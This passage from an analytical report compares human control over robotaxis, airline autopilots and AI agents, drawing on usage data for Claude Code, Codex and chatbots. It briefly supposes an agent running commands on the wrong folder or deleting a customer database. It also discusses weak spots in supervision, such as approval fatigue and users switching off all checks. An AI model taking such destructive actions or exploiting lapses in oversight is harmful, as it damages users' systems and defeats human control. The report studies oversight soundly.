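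California's figures are more useful for judging demand because Waymo was already well established there and the state publishes them. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, 50 per cent more than a year earlier. That weekly figure was only 8 per cent above the previous peak in April, and the third quarter as a whole had 3 per cent fewer rides than the second. Waymo had stopped using freeways for more than two months, which may have put some riders off during the summer.

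The share of Waymo's California miles driven without a passenger also rose, from 41.1 per cent in the second quarter to 47.9 per cent in the third. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but also that Waymo may have been preparing new areas or spreading its cars inefficiently while freeway service returned. If the fleet did outgrow demand, later ridership figures will better reflect how many people want to ride, because a shortage of cars will no longer limit ridership.

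Prices are stronger evidence than ride counts, since people might accept a driverless car only because it is cheap. In San Francisco, Waymo charged more than its competitors. Obi, an app that compares fares, collected nearly 90,000 offers there in March and April 2025, which averaged $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Waymo was about 31 per cent more expensive than Uber then, and about 13 per cent more expensive by the end of the year. Uber passengers often tip, which reduces the real difference, and the averages include offers that people turned down. Still, Waymo could not have filled its cars at such prices unless many people were willing to pay extra, perhaps for privacy, a smoother ride or the novelty.

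Waymo's riders give up control, but its remote staff still supervise the cars. They helped stopped vehicles 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. Passengers don't have to ask for this supervision or take part in it, so a robotaxi can be open to human oversight even though its customers have shown no interest in overseeing it. This weakens the link that the hopeful argument makes between customers wanting control and systems that people can supervise.

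### Why the surveys and the sales differ

The contrast is partly an illusion, because a minority can keep a large business going. Batur and Pendyala, of Arizona State University, describe a survey of 8,567 US adults in February and March 2026 in which about 7 per cent had ridden in a self-driving vehicle, fewer than the 13 per cent who told AAA they would trust one. Half a million rides a week is only about one for every 700 Americans. Waymo could keep growing for years even if most people honestly said they disliked robotaxis.

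People may also change their minds once they have tried the technology. Matthew Conde, an AAA official in Idaho, says his own trip in a self-driving car was exciting at first but felt by the end like any other ride as a passenger. Some laboratory evidence supports this. In experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use a forecasting model unchanged after a round in which they could adjust it. A change of mind with experience would also explain why the public's comfort with robotaxis fell while ridership rose, because 13 in 14 Americans have never been in one. But experience doesn't always increase demand, since most GM customers stopped paying for Super Cruise after having it for three years.

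Comparing users with non-users cannot show whether using partial automation makes drivers comfortable with it, because early buyers are unusual. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2022) surveyed regular users of three systems that all require the driver to watch the road. Among Super Cruise users, 53 per cent felt comfortable letting the car drive without watching, compared with 42 per cent of Autopilot users and 12 per cent of those using Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The low figure for Nissan's system suggests that regular use alone does not make drivers comfortable.

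The owners also differed. According to IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, most owners of Super Cruise and Autopilot were men, while ProPILOT owners were about evenly split between men and women. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, and a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. People who already liked automation may have chosen the more automated cars, or the hands-free design may have encouraged owners to relax. Either way, the tastes of early Tesla and Cadillac owners are a poor guide to those of later buyers. The same caution applies to the 75 per cent of new Tesla customers who take FSD, because people who dislike automation can buy another brand, and Musk says that some people come into the shops for FSD and will take "whatever car it comes with".

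Another possible explanation is that drivers want either to drive or to be driven, and have little interest in supervising. Many people in the 2022 IIHS survey thought hands-free lane centring would make driving more stressful than hands-on lane centring, perhaps because they would have to watch a system they were no longer operating. The low renewal rate for Super Cruise fits this explanation, as does the finding by Daziano and colleagues that demand is high among some people, modest among others and absent among the rest. The main evidence against it is that survey respondents have moved towards partial automation, which requires constant supervision. They may think of this as driving with some help rather than watching a machine. It will be easier to test the explanation if Tesla sells supervised and unsupervised driving side by side. If people will pay much more for the unsupervised version,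 then many of today's subscribers are putting up with supervision because they have no alternative.

For robotaxis, the most convincing explanation is that riders compare Waymo with a taxi. Someone who calls an Uber has already decided not to drive, so she gives up no control by choosing a Waymo. Her k is the same in both cars and doesn't affect the decision, which depends on price, comfort and safety. She is only replacing a human driver with a machine, which fits Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's laboratory finding that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to another person. Waymo's growth is therefore good evidence that people will accept a machine in place of a stranger, but weak evidence that they would let one replace them as drivers. Households selling their cars because robotaxis had become good enough would be stronger evidence, but we can't tell from ride counts whether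 that is happening.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. A programmer who hands her own work to an agent is like a driver giving up the wheel, but her employer is more like the taxi passenger, because he was already paying someone else to write the code.

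## How pilots and airlines use the autopilot

An airline chooses the aircraft its pilots fly and sets the policy they follow when using the autopilot. Airliners have had autopilots for decades, so they show how much users' wishes count when their employer is the customer.

### What the automation does

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls to hold a heading and altitude, and an auto-throttle adjusts engine power to control speed. Before departure, the crew can load a whole route into the flight management system, which then guides the autopilot from one point to the next. A flight director only shows a pilot how to move the controls to stay on the route, and she moves them herself.

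The US Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) describes four levels of cockpit automation. At the highest level, the aircraft follows the programmed route. At the second, the autopilot stays on but the pilots enter changes of heading, speed and altitude. At the third, a pilot flies by hand with the flight director's guidance, and at the lowest, without it. The crew is responsible for the flight path at every level, according to *Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). An autopilot is therefore closer to partial automation in a car than to a robotaxi.

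Pilots usually take off and land by hand. Some switch the autopilot on at about 400 or 500 feet and others wait until 10,000 feet, according to *Aircraft Handling and Manual Flying Skills* (2020), a survey of 5,650 pilots by IATA, the airlines' trade association. On the way down, most switch it off about 1,000 feet above the ground.

Senior FAA officials estimate that planes are under automation for 90 per cent of flight time. This is the best available figure, but the Office of Inspector General reports that no industry-wide analysis supports it. Only two of the nine airlines its auditors visited had analysed how much their own pilots used the autopilot. The share must also depend on the length of the flight. If a pilot flies by hand for ten minutes in total, the automation flies about 83 per cent of a one-hour flight and 98 per cent of a ten-hour flight.

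### Who decides when to use it

On long flights, air traffic rules require automatic altitude control for most of the journey. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, aircraft may fly 1,000 feet above one another instead of 2,000, which saves fuel and makes room for more traffic. The US regulation, reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires aircraft there to have an automatic system that can hold altitude to within 65 feet in calm air, or 130 feet for some aircraft. Under the FAA's *AC 91-85B* (2019), that system must be "operative and engaged" during level cruise.

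At lower altitudes, the airline's policy matters more. The FAA does not generally require pilots to use automation, but two of the nine airlines that the inspector general's staff visited discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" environments, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that airline policies range from full automation at all times except take-off and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible.

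Policy also varies greatly between regions. In IATA's survey, 57 per cent of pilots based in Europe said their airline allowed and supported hand flying without limitations, compared with 13 per cent in the Middle East and North Africa. Pilots' habits followed the same pattern. In Europe, 943 pilots reported recent hand flying during approaches, and 877 reported it only during take-off and landing. In the Middle East and North Africa, the numbers were 406 and 938. Pilots in the two regions may also differ in training and experience, but personal preference alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

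Airlines can also discourage hand flying without forbidding it. They monitor flight data to flag flights that go outside set limits, and some pilots told IATA that managers used the data to punish them. One wrote that staying with the automation was "safer for my job prospects". Others said their company's culture discouraged hand flying even though its manuals encouraged it.

### What pilots say and what they do

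Pilots have long worried about losing their skills. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* reports on an EASA survey of 151 people, published in 2013. Eighty per cent said that basic flying skills decline when pilots don't practise by actually flying the aircraft. Sixty-eight per cent thought pilots might be unable to recover the aircraft when the automation disconnects. All but two said that training in basic airmanship and manual flying would be useful.

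In IATA's larger survey, about four in five respondents said that hand-flying practice never becomes less important, but many reported doing little of it on approaches.

| Systems switched off during an approach | Pilots who answered | Said they flew no approaches this way |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 3,276 | 19% |
| Autopilot and auto-throttle | 3,155 | 44% |
| Autopilot, auto-throttle and flight director | 3,113 | 53% |

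These figures come from pilots' own accounts, not from flight recordings. The pilots may also have understood the question differently from one another, since 526 said they flew every approach with the autopilot off. Some may have counted any approach that ended in a manual landing, and others only those they flew by hand from the start.

Even so, the gap between opinion and practice is wide, and the airlines' rules explain only part of it. Thirty-seven per cent of pilots said they had at some point been reluctant to disengage the autopilot, for reasons including company policy, tiredness, bad weather, busy airspace and lack of practice. Seventy-nine per cent said they would keep the automation on if they lost track of the aircraft's situation, nearly all of them to reduce their workload. That can be sensible, because it gives the crew time to work out what is happening.

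Several pilots called hand flying the most enjoyable part of the job, so k, the value of deciding or acting for oneself, is probably above zero for them. A programmer who checks an agent's work spends extra time on it, but pilots who fly by hand do not, because they have to stay in the cockpit anyway. Hand flying does take more effort and risk a reprimand, and many pilots apparently don't think it is worth that.

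Airline managers also say they want pilots to practise flying by hand more. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of heads of training, training managers and chief pilots at 22 or 23 airlines (the article gives both numbers). Most favoured hand-flying practice on ordinary flights, but they disagreed about making any of it compulsory. Thirty per cent said they knew little about how well their pilots could fly by hand. Respondents also said that many airlines discourage or prohibit this practice, and that pilots fear being flagged by the monitoring system. An airline may therefore want its pilots to be good at flying by hand but still prefer that they use the automation on any given flight.

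### The effect on skill

Pilots tend to overestimate their skills, so their own ratings are a poor guide to how automation has affected those skills. In a 2010 test of 30 experienced airline pilots, cited by the Office of Inspector General, 80 per cent said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The group's average scores on the manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 out of 5, below the 4 needed to meet the FAA's standard.

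The Office of Inspector General also cites a 2014 NASA experiment that tested physical and mental skills separately. Sixteen pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. All had practised flying without an autopilot or flight director in their early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes.

The pilots' physical skills had held up fairly well. When they flew arrivals by hand, they made somewhat more speed and altitude errors than with the autopilot, but the differences were too small to rule out chance. Few of their mistakes were serious.

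The pilots had much more trouble with the mental work of flying. The researchers took away the flight management system and had them navigate with older radio equipment. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing. Most could operate the radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were or what to do next.

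The researchers then secretly disabled the warnings that would normally alert the crew to instrument failures, and made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many handled it badly. With a faulty altimeter, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. With false airspeed readings, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, which sounds when the wings are close to losing lift. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

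Wandering attention may partly explain the decline. When the researchers asked pilots what they were thinking about, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time with full automation and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without a flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The experiment cannot show that automation caused the decline, because it involved 16 pilots and had no earlier test of the same people. It was also harder than a real flight, because the copilot was working for the researchers and did not point out mistakes.

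The result still matters for human control of AI, because supervisors mainly need the mental skills. These pilots had learned those skills thoroughly and still struggled. Catalini and colleagues predict that junior staff will lose the chance to learn by doing routine work themselves, so those staff may struggle more.

### What the regulators did

In 2016, the Office of Inspector General criticised the FAA for having no process to ensure that airline pilots could both monitor automation and fly without it. It found that only 5 of 19 simulator training plans specifically mentioned monitoring, and that none of the initial simulator programmes at nine airlines stated how long pilots had to practise manual flying. It recommended that the FAA develop ways to measure monitoring skill and standards for judging whether pilots get enough manual practice.

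The FAA accepted the second recommendation but only part of the first, because it did not want training to be based on such measurements. It pointed to a training rule it had issued in 2013, but the auditors replied that the FAA had not shown the rule would provide enough practice.

Airlines had to comply with that rule by March 2019. It requires simulator training in skills such as recovering from a stall, coping with unreliable airspeed readings and flying departures and arrivals by hand. That month, inspector general Scovel told a Senate subcommittee that the FAA had taken steps to emphasise manual flying and monitoring, as his office had recommended (Scovel, 2019, *Perspectives on Overseeing the Safety of the U.S. Air Transportation System*).

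The FAA went further in its 2022 guidance, urging airlines to let pilots regularly fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and potentially entire flights. EASA is more cautious and wants airlines to assess when such practice is suitable. Neither agency's guidance is binding. EASA also recommends monitoring flight data to check how manual flying affects precision, but pilots say this monitoring is one reason they avoid flying by hand. IATA suggests using the data without punishing anyone, which might remove that deterrent if pilots trusted airlines to follow the suggestion.

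### Why two pilots remain

Airlines pay two pilots for the whole flight whether or not the autopilot is on, so they could save much more by removing a pilot than by using the automation more. European law prevents this by requiring at least two pilots on large commercial aircraft. In 2021, EASA began studying whether that could change, citing technological progress and the needs of the aviation industry. It considered leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise and, at a later stage, having only one pilot for the whole flight.

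EASA concluded in June 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that even the first option was as safe as flying with two pilots. A lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy, and a colleague woken to help might not be alert straight away. Nobody would be there to cross-check the pilot's actions or take over during a toilet break. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit technology in two-pilot operations first, so AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) describes a pause rather than a permanent rejection.

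AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) says that the pause followed strong opposition from pilots' unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association. Unions have jobs to protect as well as passengers, so their opposition is weak evidence about safety. The published conclusion rests on the research. Critics say that commercial interests drove the proposal, according to African Pilot's *Single pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*.

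More automation is technically possible. Flyer's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* shows an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots kept their hands near the controls. In *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, Dubois expects that such Airbus projects may stay at the research stage for some years because regulators do not support them.

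Passengers' attitudes have had little chance to affect the outcome. Nobody can buy a ticket on a pilotless airliner, so we can't compare what people say about flying on one with what they would do. Many travellers would probably refuse at first, but robotaxi ridership grew even while most Americans told AAA they wouldn't choose to ride in one. A cheaper fare or a few years without accidents might change travellers' minds. None of the main concerns EASA lists is about whether passengers would accept the change.

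### Demand in the cockpit and demand for AI

Pilots value flying by hand, but that has done little to limit automation, because airlines buy the aircraft and benefit from lower fuel use and more precise flying. The two-pilot rule, in contrast, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a pilot, and an airline cannot avoid the rule by showing that the savings outweigh a small extra risk. Pilots have had more influence through their unions than as users. Employees who use AI agents at work may be in a similar position, with an employer who chooses the tool and its settings, but most have no similar rule to keep them in charge.

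Consumer AI differs from aviation in other ways that limit the comparison. Regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers, and its pilots must pass tests on that type of aircraft and keep training in simulators. Pilots share their passengers' danger, which gives them a strong reason to supervise well. Someone who installs an AI agent at home needs no training, has no colleague to cross-check her and may never learn of harm the agent does to strangers. If experienced pilots lose some of the skills they need for supervision, untrained users are unlikely to do better. But she can change the agent's settings or stop using it whenever she likes, so her wish for control could affect what she uses far more than a pilot's does.

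## How people use AI agents, and what they say they want

Usage records from companies that sell AI agents show how much control people keep when they could let an AI work alone, and recent surveys show how much control they say they want.

### What workers say

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao, Zope and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Workers rated how much they would want an AI to do each task for them completely, from 1 ("Not at all") to 5 ("Entirely"). They also placed each task on a five-point Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI handles the task alone, at H3 the worker and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement. AI experts then rated the same tasks by what current systems could do.

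For 46.1 per cent of the 844 tasks, workers' average rating of how much they wanted full automation was above the midpoint of the scale, even after they had considered whether they enjoyed the task and might lose their job. Their most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. H3, an equal partnership between worker and AI, was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers wanted more human involvement than experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, the same amount for 26.9 per cent, and less for about a quarter.

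The popularity of equal partnership is weaker evidence for the hopeful argument than it seems, because workers rated how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", rather than how much they wanted. Someone who would gladly never fill in another expense report, but who expects an AI to get it wrong, would say that a lot of collaboration is needed. That rating reflects doubts about the AI's reliability, and it should change if the AI improves.

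Workers' spoken comments suggest the same. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent expressed fears or other negative feelings. Of these, 45 per cent doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23 per cent feared losing their jobs, and 16 per cent mentioned its lack of human qualities. This last category included the wish to keep making decisions, so by this count no more than about one worker in 20 mentioned control. Others may value control without having mentioned it.

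Workers in the arts, design and media were much less favourable, welcoming automation for only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One participant wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation." This fits the laboratory evidence that people resist AI most on tasks tied to their identity.

People who already use AI seem to want help with some work and relief from the rest. In April 2026, Anthropic began surveying users of its Claude models. It published the first results in the June edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic asked roughly 9,700 users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. More than half hoped to work with AI on things they found meaningful, and more than half hoped AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so some must have hoped for both. About 30 per cent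 of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of US workers, and only 12 per cent were women.

### What the public says about control and money

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans’ lives* reports that a majority of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Assistive AI offers a different kind of control. A woman who objects to her bank using AI to assess loan applications can't stop it by choosing a different AI product for herself. Her objection might lead her to support regulation, but we can infer little from it about what she would buy.

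Two surveys found that many Americans are uncomfortable with letting AI agents spend their money. In November 2026, Bacudo (2026), in *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*, reported on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a company that sells fraud prevention. Half were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details, even for a purchase they had requested. Discomfort was highest among Boomers, at 65 per cent, followed by Generation X at 52 per cent, Generation Z at 47 per cent and Millennials at 34 per cent. According to Randall (2026), in *Most Americans are OK with AI managing their money*, a survey by FIS, a financial technology company, found that most people were comfortable with AI watching over their money but not with AI spending it.

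Other polls sound more favourable. MediaPost's *Study* (2026) reports that 69 per cent of Americans told the agency Croud they were open to AI making purchases for them. But *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) says that only one consumer in ten trusts agents to complete transactions without approval. The same people could hold all these views. A shopper may like the idea of an agent buying her groceries, but worry about giving it her card number and want to see the basket before she pays. The sponsors also have opposite interests, since worry about fraud helps SEON sell its products and enthusiasm for AI shopping may help Croud win clients.

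People can also worry about an agent using their credit card without wanting to make every decision themselves. SEON's respondents were considering a purchase they had already asked for, so they had made the main decision. They may have feared theft or a wrong order, which a spending limit or a guaranteed refund could address without requiring their approval. In the decision rule, those measures reduce L, the user's loss from a failure. A company could therefore satisfy many of these customers and still sell them an autonomous agent.

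SEON's survey also found that 68 per cent of adults used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, though many of them probably had chatbots in mind. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 1 per cent of OpenAI's active users with personal accounts had used Codex, its agent for writing software and doing other computer work, in the previous 28 days. The true share of people using agents is higher, because Codex is only one agent and ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code, but the Codex figure is still hard to reconcile with SEON's 68 per cent.

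### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed record of how people supervise an agent. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to connect to Claude. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but in the API data it could see only separate actions, such as running a command or sending a message. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had an AI model classify the data and did not read the conversations, so they could not check most of the classifications by hand.

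Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent started working until it finished or asked a question, or the user stopped it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns were rare but grew quickly. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

The increase was steady, with no sudden jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests people were also changing how they used the agent, perhaps by trusting it with larger jobs. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Turn length is an imperfect measure of supervision, because a programmer can watch a 45-minute turn closely or ignore a 45-second one.

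More experienced users delegated more to Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let it run on full auto-approve in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's later study *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical session has about four turns. At that rate, interruptions increase from about one every five sessions to about one every three.

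People can trust the agent more and also stop it more, because someone who approves each action can deal with a bad one before it happens. If Claude asks to run a command on the wrong folder, she refuses and explains what she meant, without interrupting anything. If she has turned on auto-approve, the command runs, and she has to notice it and press stop. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

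That is a reasonable explanation, but the averages don't establish it, because they don't show whether the people who auto-approve are the same ones who interrupt. Some experienced users may have stopped watching while others supervise more actively than before, which would produce the same averages. Anthropic also mentions that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however much the user trusts the agent.

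Nor does every interruption correct a mistake. Anthropic sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason:

- 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction.
- 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.
- 7 per cent came when the user had enough help to continue alone.
- 7 per cent came when the user wanted to take the next step personally, such as testing the program.
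- 5 per cent changed the requirements partway through.

The fourth reason is the closest to a wish for control, but the user may just have thought she would do the step better. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The decision rule predicts that interventions will fall as an AI becomes more reliable.

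The heaviest users are also unlike most people. The auto-approve figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable or unpleasant had probably stopped using it long before, and their leaving may explain part of the rise from 20 to 40 per cent.

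On the other hand, the default setting makes the result stronger evidence of what these users wanted. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed its settings, so everyone counted as using auto-approve had chosen it. A higher figure today would be weaker evidence, because auto mode is now the usual starting point. The old default may also have slowed the change, because some new users who would have liked auto-approve had not yet found it.

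People supervised complex work less closely than simple work. On the API, 87 per cent of actions in very simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Both numbers are probably too high, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes more time and increases the burden of supervision, c·t. Failures in complex tasks may also do more harm, which ought to make people supervise them more closely, but most of this work was low-risk. Anthropic classified only 0.8 per cent of all actions as irreversible.

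The agent also affects how often a person gets to decide. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval before acting. This gives users some control and takes little of their time, but only when the agent chooses to stop.

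### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. It describes approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. If this happens, many of these users have only nominal control over what the agent does.

The 93 per cent acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are fatigued, though. If 93 of every 100 commands were harmless, users who supervised perfectly would accept those and refuse the other seven, giving the same rate. To tell fatigue from good judgement, researchers would have to compare how often people accept harmful and harmless commands, or test whether they become less careful over a long session.

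Even if users read every prompt carefully, the prompts would be expensive. If each takes ten seconds to read and answer, a programmer who gets 100 in a day and refuses seven spends about 17 minutes on them, or $11 of her time at $40 an hour. That is about $1.60 per refusal, which is cheap if one of the seven stops the agent from deleting a customer database, but not if they only stop it from naming files badly.

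Before auto mode, Claude Code users could avoid the approval prompts in two ways. They could use a sandbox, which isolates the agent to block certain dangerous actions but has to be configured for each new capability. Or they could switch off all the checks, which takes no effort but which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. Users who set up a sandbox wanted fewer interruptions and were willing to work to keep their protection. They gave the agent more autonomy, but that doesn't show they disliked oversight. Counts of how many people leave manual approval include both these users and those who no longer care what the agent does, without distinguishing between them.

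Running several agents at once makes the shortage of attention worse. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10 per cent of Codex users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive agents there worked six hours for every hour employees worked in August 2026. Even non-technical employees would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. They responded by building tools to show what the agents were doing. Few companies use AI this heavily, but this suggests that people with too many agents to check may still want a way to oversee them.

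### Who decides what in a coding session

Programmers seem to care more about controlling the plan than about approving commands. Anthropic's later study of Claude Code analysed about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and judged whether the person or Claude had made them. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change and which commands to run).

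On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions. This division fits the small control premiums found in the laboratory, which would justify a brief review but not doing the job by hand. A programmer can take one minute to ask for a faster login page and rule out changes to the database. Choosing every file and command herself could take all afternoon, so she makes the quick decisions that matter most to her and leaves the rest to the agent.

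People who knew more about a task got more work out of each instruction. The classifier rated users' expertise from what they wrote. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions by Claude, while an expert's led to 12 and produced about five times as much text. This is some evidence against the prediction from Aghion and Tirole's theory that people delegate the decisions they understand least. Experts may write instructions that an agent can follow for longer, or feel confident that they will catch its mistakes. However, the comparison covers only people who had already decided to use an agent, and novices may have handed over a larger share of the thinking in fewer steps.

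Agents are also spreading quickly in programming. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding-agent activity more than doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, and that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. Neither figure measures how many programmers have stopped using autocomplete, the assistive feature that suggests the next few words or lines of code. Many may use both, and accepting a suggestion leaves no trace in the finished project. Johnston and colleagues cite research by Sarkar on an AI programming platform, which found that agents shifted programmers' work from typing code towards delegating it. They also cite SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions in which programmers frequently had to correct their agents.

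Programming is unusually well suited to AI agents because its results are easy to test and undo. Software engineering made up nearly half of the actions on Anthropic's API, while no other field made up more than a few per cent. In law or medicine, checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it. Anthropic expects that trust could therefore grow more slowly in those fields. If so, lawyers and doctors might keep approving individual steps for longer than programmers have.

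### Advice and delegation in chatbots

Most people use AI through a chatbot, where the balance between help and delegation has stayed fairly even. Anthropic's Economic Index divides conversations into augmentation and automation. In augmentation, the user works on something with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check their work. In automation, the user gives Claude a task with little further input, or only sends back corrections until it is done. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) compared a year of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer website. The August percentages below are calculated from the changes it reported.

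| Month | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Augmentation then rose slightly to 53 per cent in February 2026, according to the news site PPC Land. Automation was therefore only a little more common at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, even though models improved during the year. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory of earlier conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Some people who wanted to automate their work may also have switched from the chatbot to Claude Code. Anthropic reports in its March edition that programming tasks were moving from Claude.ai to its API, where Claude Code's activity appears.

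OpenAI found a similar balance in a study described in ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for*. Nearly half of use was "asking", or seeking information to help with a decision. Another 40 per cent was "doing", or having ChatGPT produce something or complete a task. The rest was "expressing", such as telling it about their feelings. OpenAI took this as a sign that people value ChatGPT most as an adviser.

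Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's categories separate assistive AI from autonomous agents. If someone asks a chatbot to translate a letter, Anthropic counts that as automation and OpenAI would count it as doing. But the user still reads the translation and decides whether to send it, so the AI has only assisted. The records show that people like having AI write text for them, but not whether they would also let it send the letter, so a rise in automation wouldn't necessarily mean that people want less control.

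The product also seems to influence how much people delegate. In its June 2026 edition, Anthropic rated Claude's freedom to make decisions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat products. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session with the same result had one prompt. A gap remained when Anthropic compared only conversations with the same model. People who want to delegate may choose Claude Code for that reason, so its design may not have caused the whole gap. Still, a company can probably change how much control its customers keep by changing the product they open first.

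Experience has a different effect in chat than in Claude Code, where experienced users auto-approved more. Anthropic (2026) found in its March edition that people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to work through a task with it step by step, and less likely to give it a single instruction. The difference may come from the work. Long-standing chat users brought more professional and more demanding tasks, and discussing a draft may be the best way to improve it. A programmer can let the agent continue because tests will reveal many of its mistakes. If so, people learn with experience where their involvement improves the result, rather than simply wanting more or less control.

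### Businesses delegate more

Companies that connect their own software to Claude use it mostly for automation, partly because a program that sorts thousands of customer emails has no user to talk to. The March edition of the Economic Index reports that automation fell sharply on the API by February 2026, which seems to contradict the general trend. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified. Claude Code divides a programming job into many small requests, so the classifier may assess only a single step of what a person would recognize as a delegated project.

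OpenAI's records show a large gap between consumers and businesses. Johnston and colleagues compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026, measuring output as the amount of text and code the two products generated.

| Type of account | Share of output that came from Codex |
|---|---|
| Personal | 16.5% |
| Business and enterprise | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | 99.8% |

OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) gives almost the same figure for enterprise customers, 64 per cent, and describes it as a move from asking to doing. But an agent produces far more text than a chatbot because it writes whole files and records its steps. Only 17.3 per cent of active users on business and enterprise accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, so a minority generated most of the output while most people still used only the chatbot. OpenAI profits when companies do more with its products,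 so it has a reason to emphasise the larger number.

Agent use is also growing outside programming. From February 2026, the number of people using Codex each week at OpenAI's enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal work and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering. Such multiples can reflect very small starting numbers, and they don't mean that more lawyers than engineers use Codex. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office tasks, offers better evidence of breadth. The Decoder reports on 1.2 million Cowork sessions from over 600,000 organisations in May 2026. About half the use was for business operations and written work. People mostly gave it routine jobs, such as generating reports and preparing presentations, which resemble the tedious tasks that workers told Shao and colleagues they would like to hand over.

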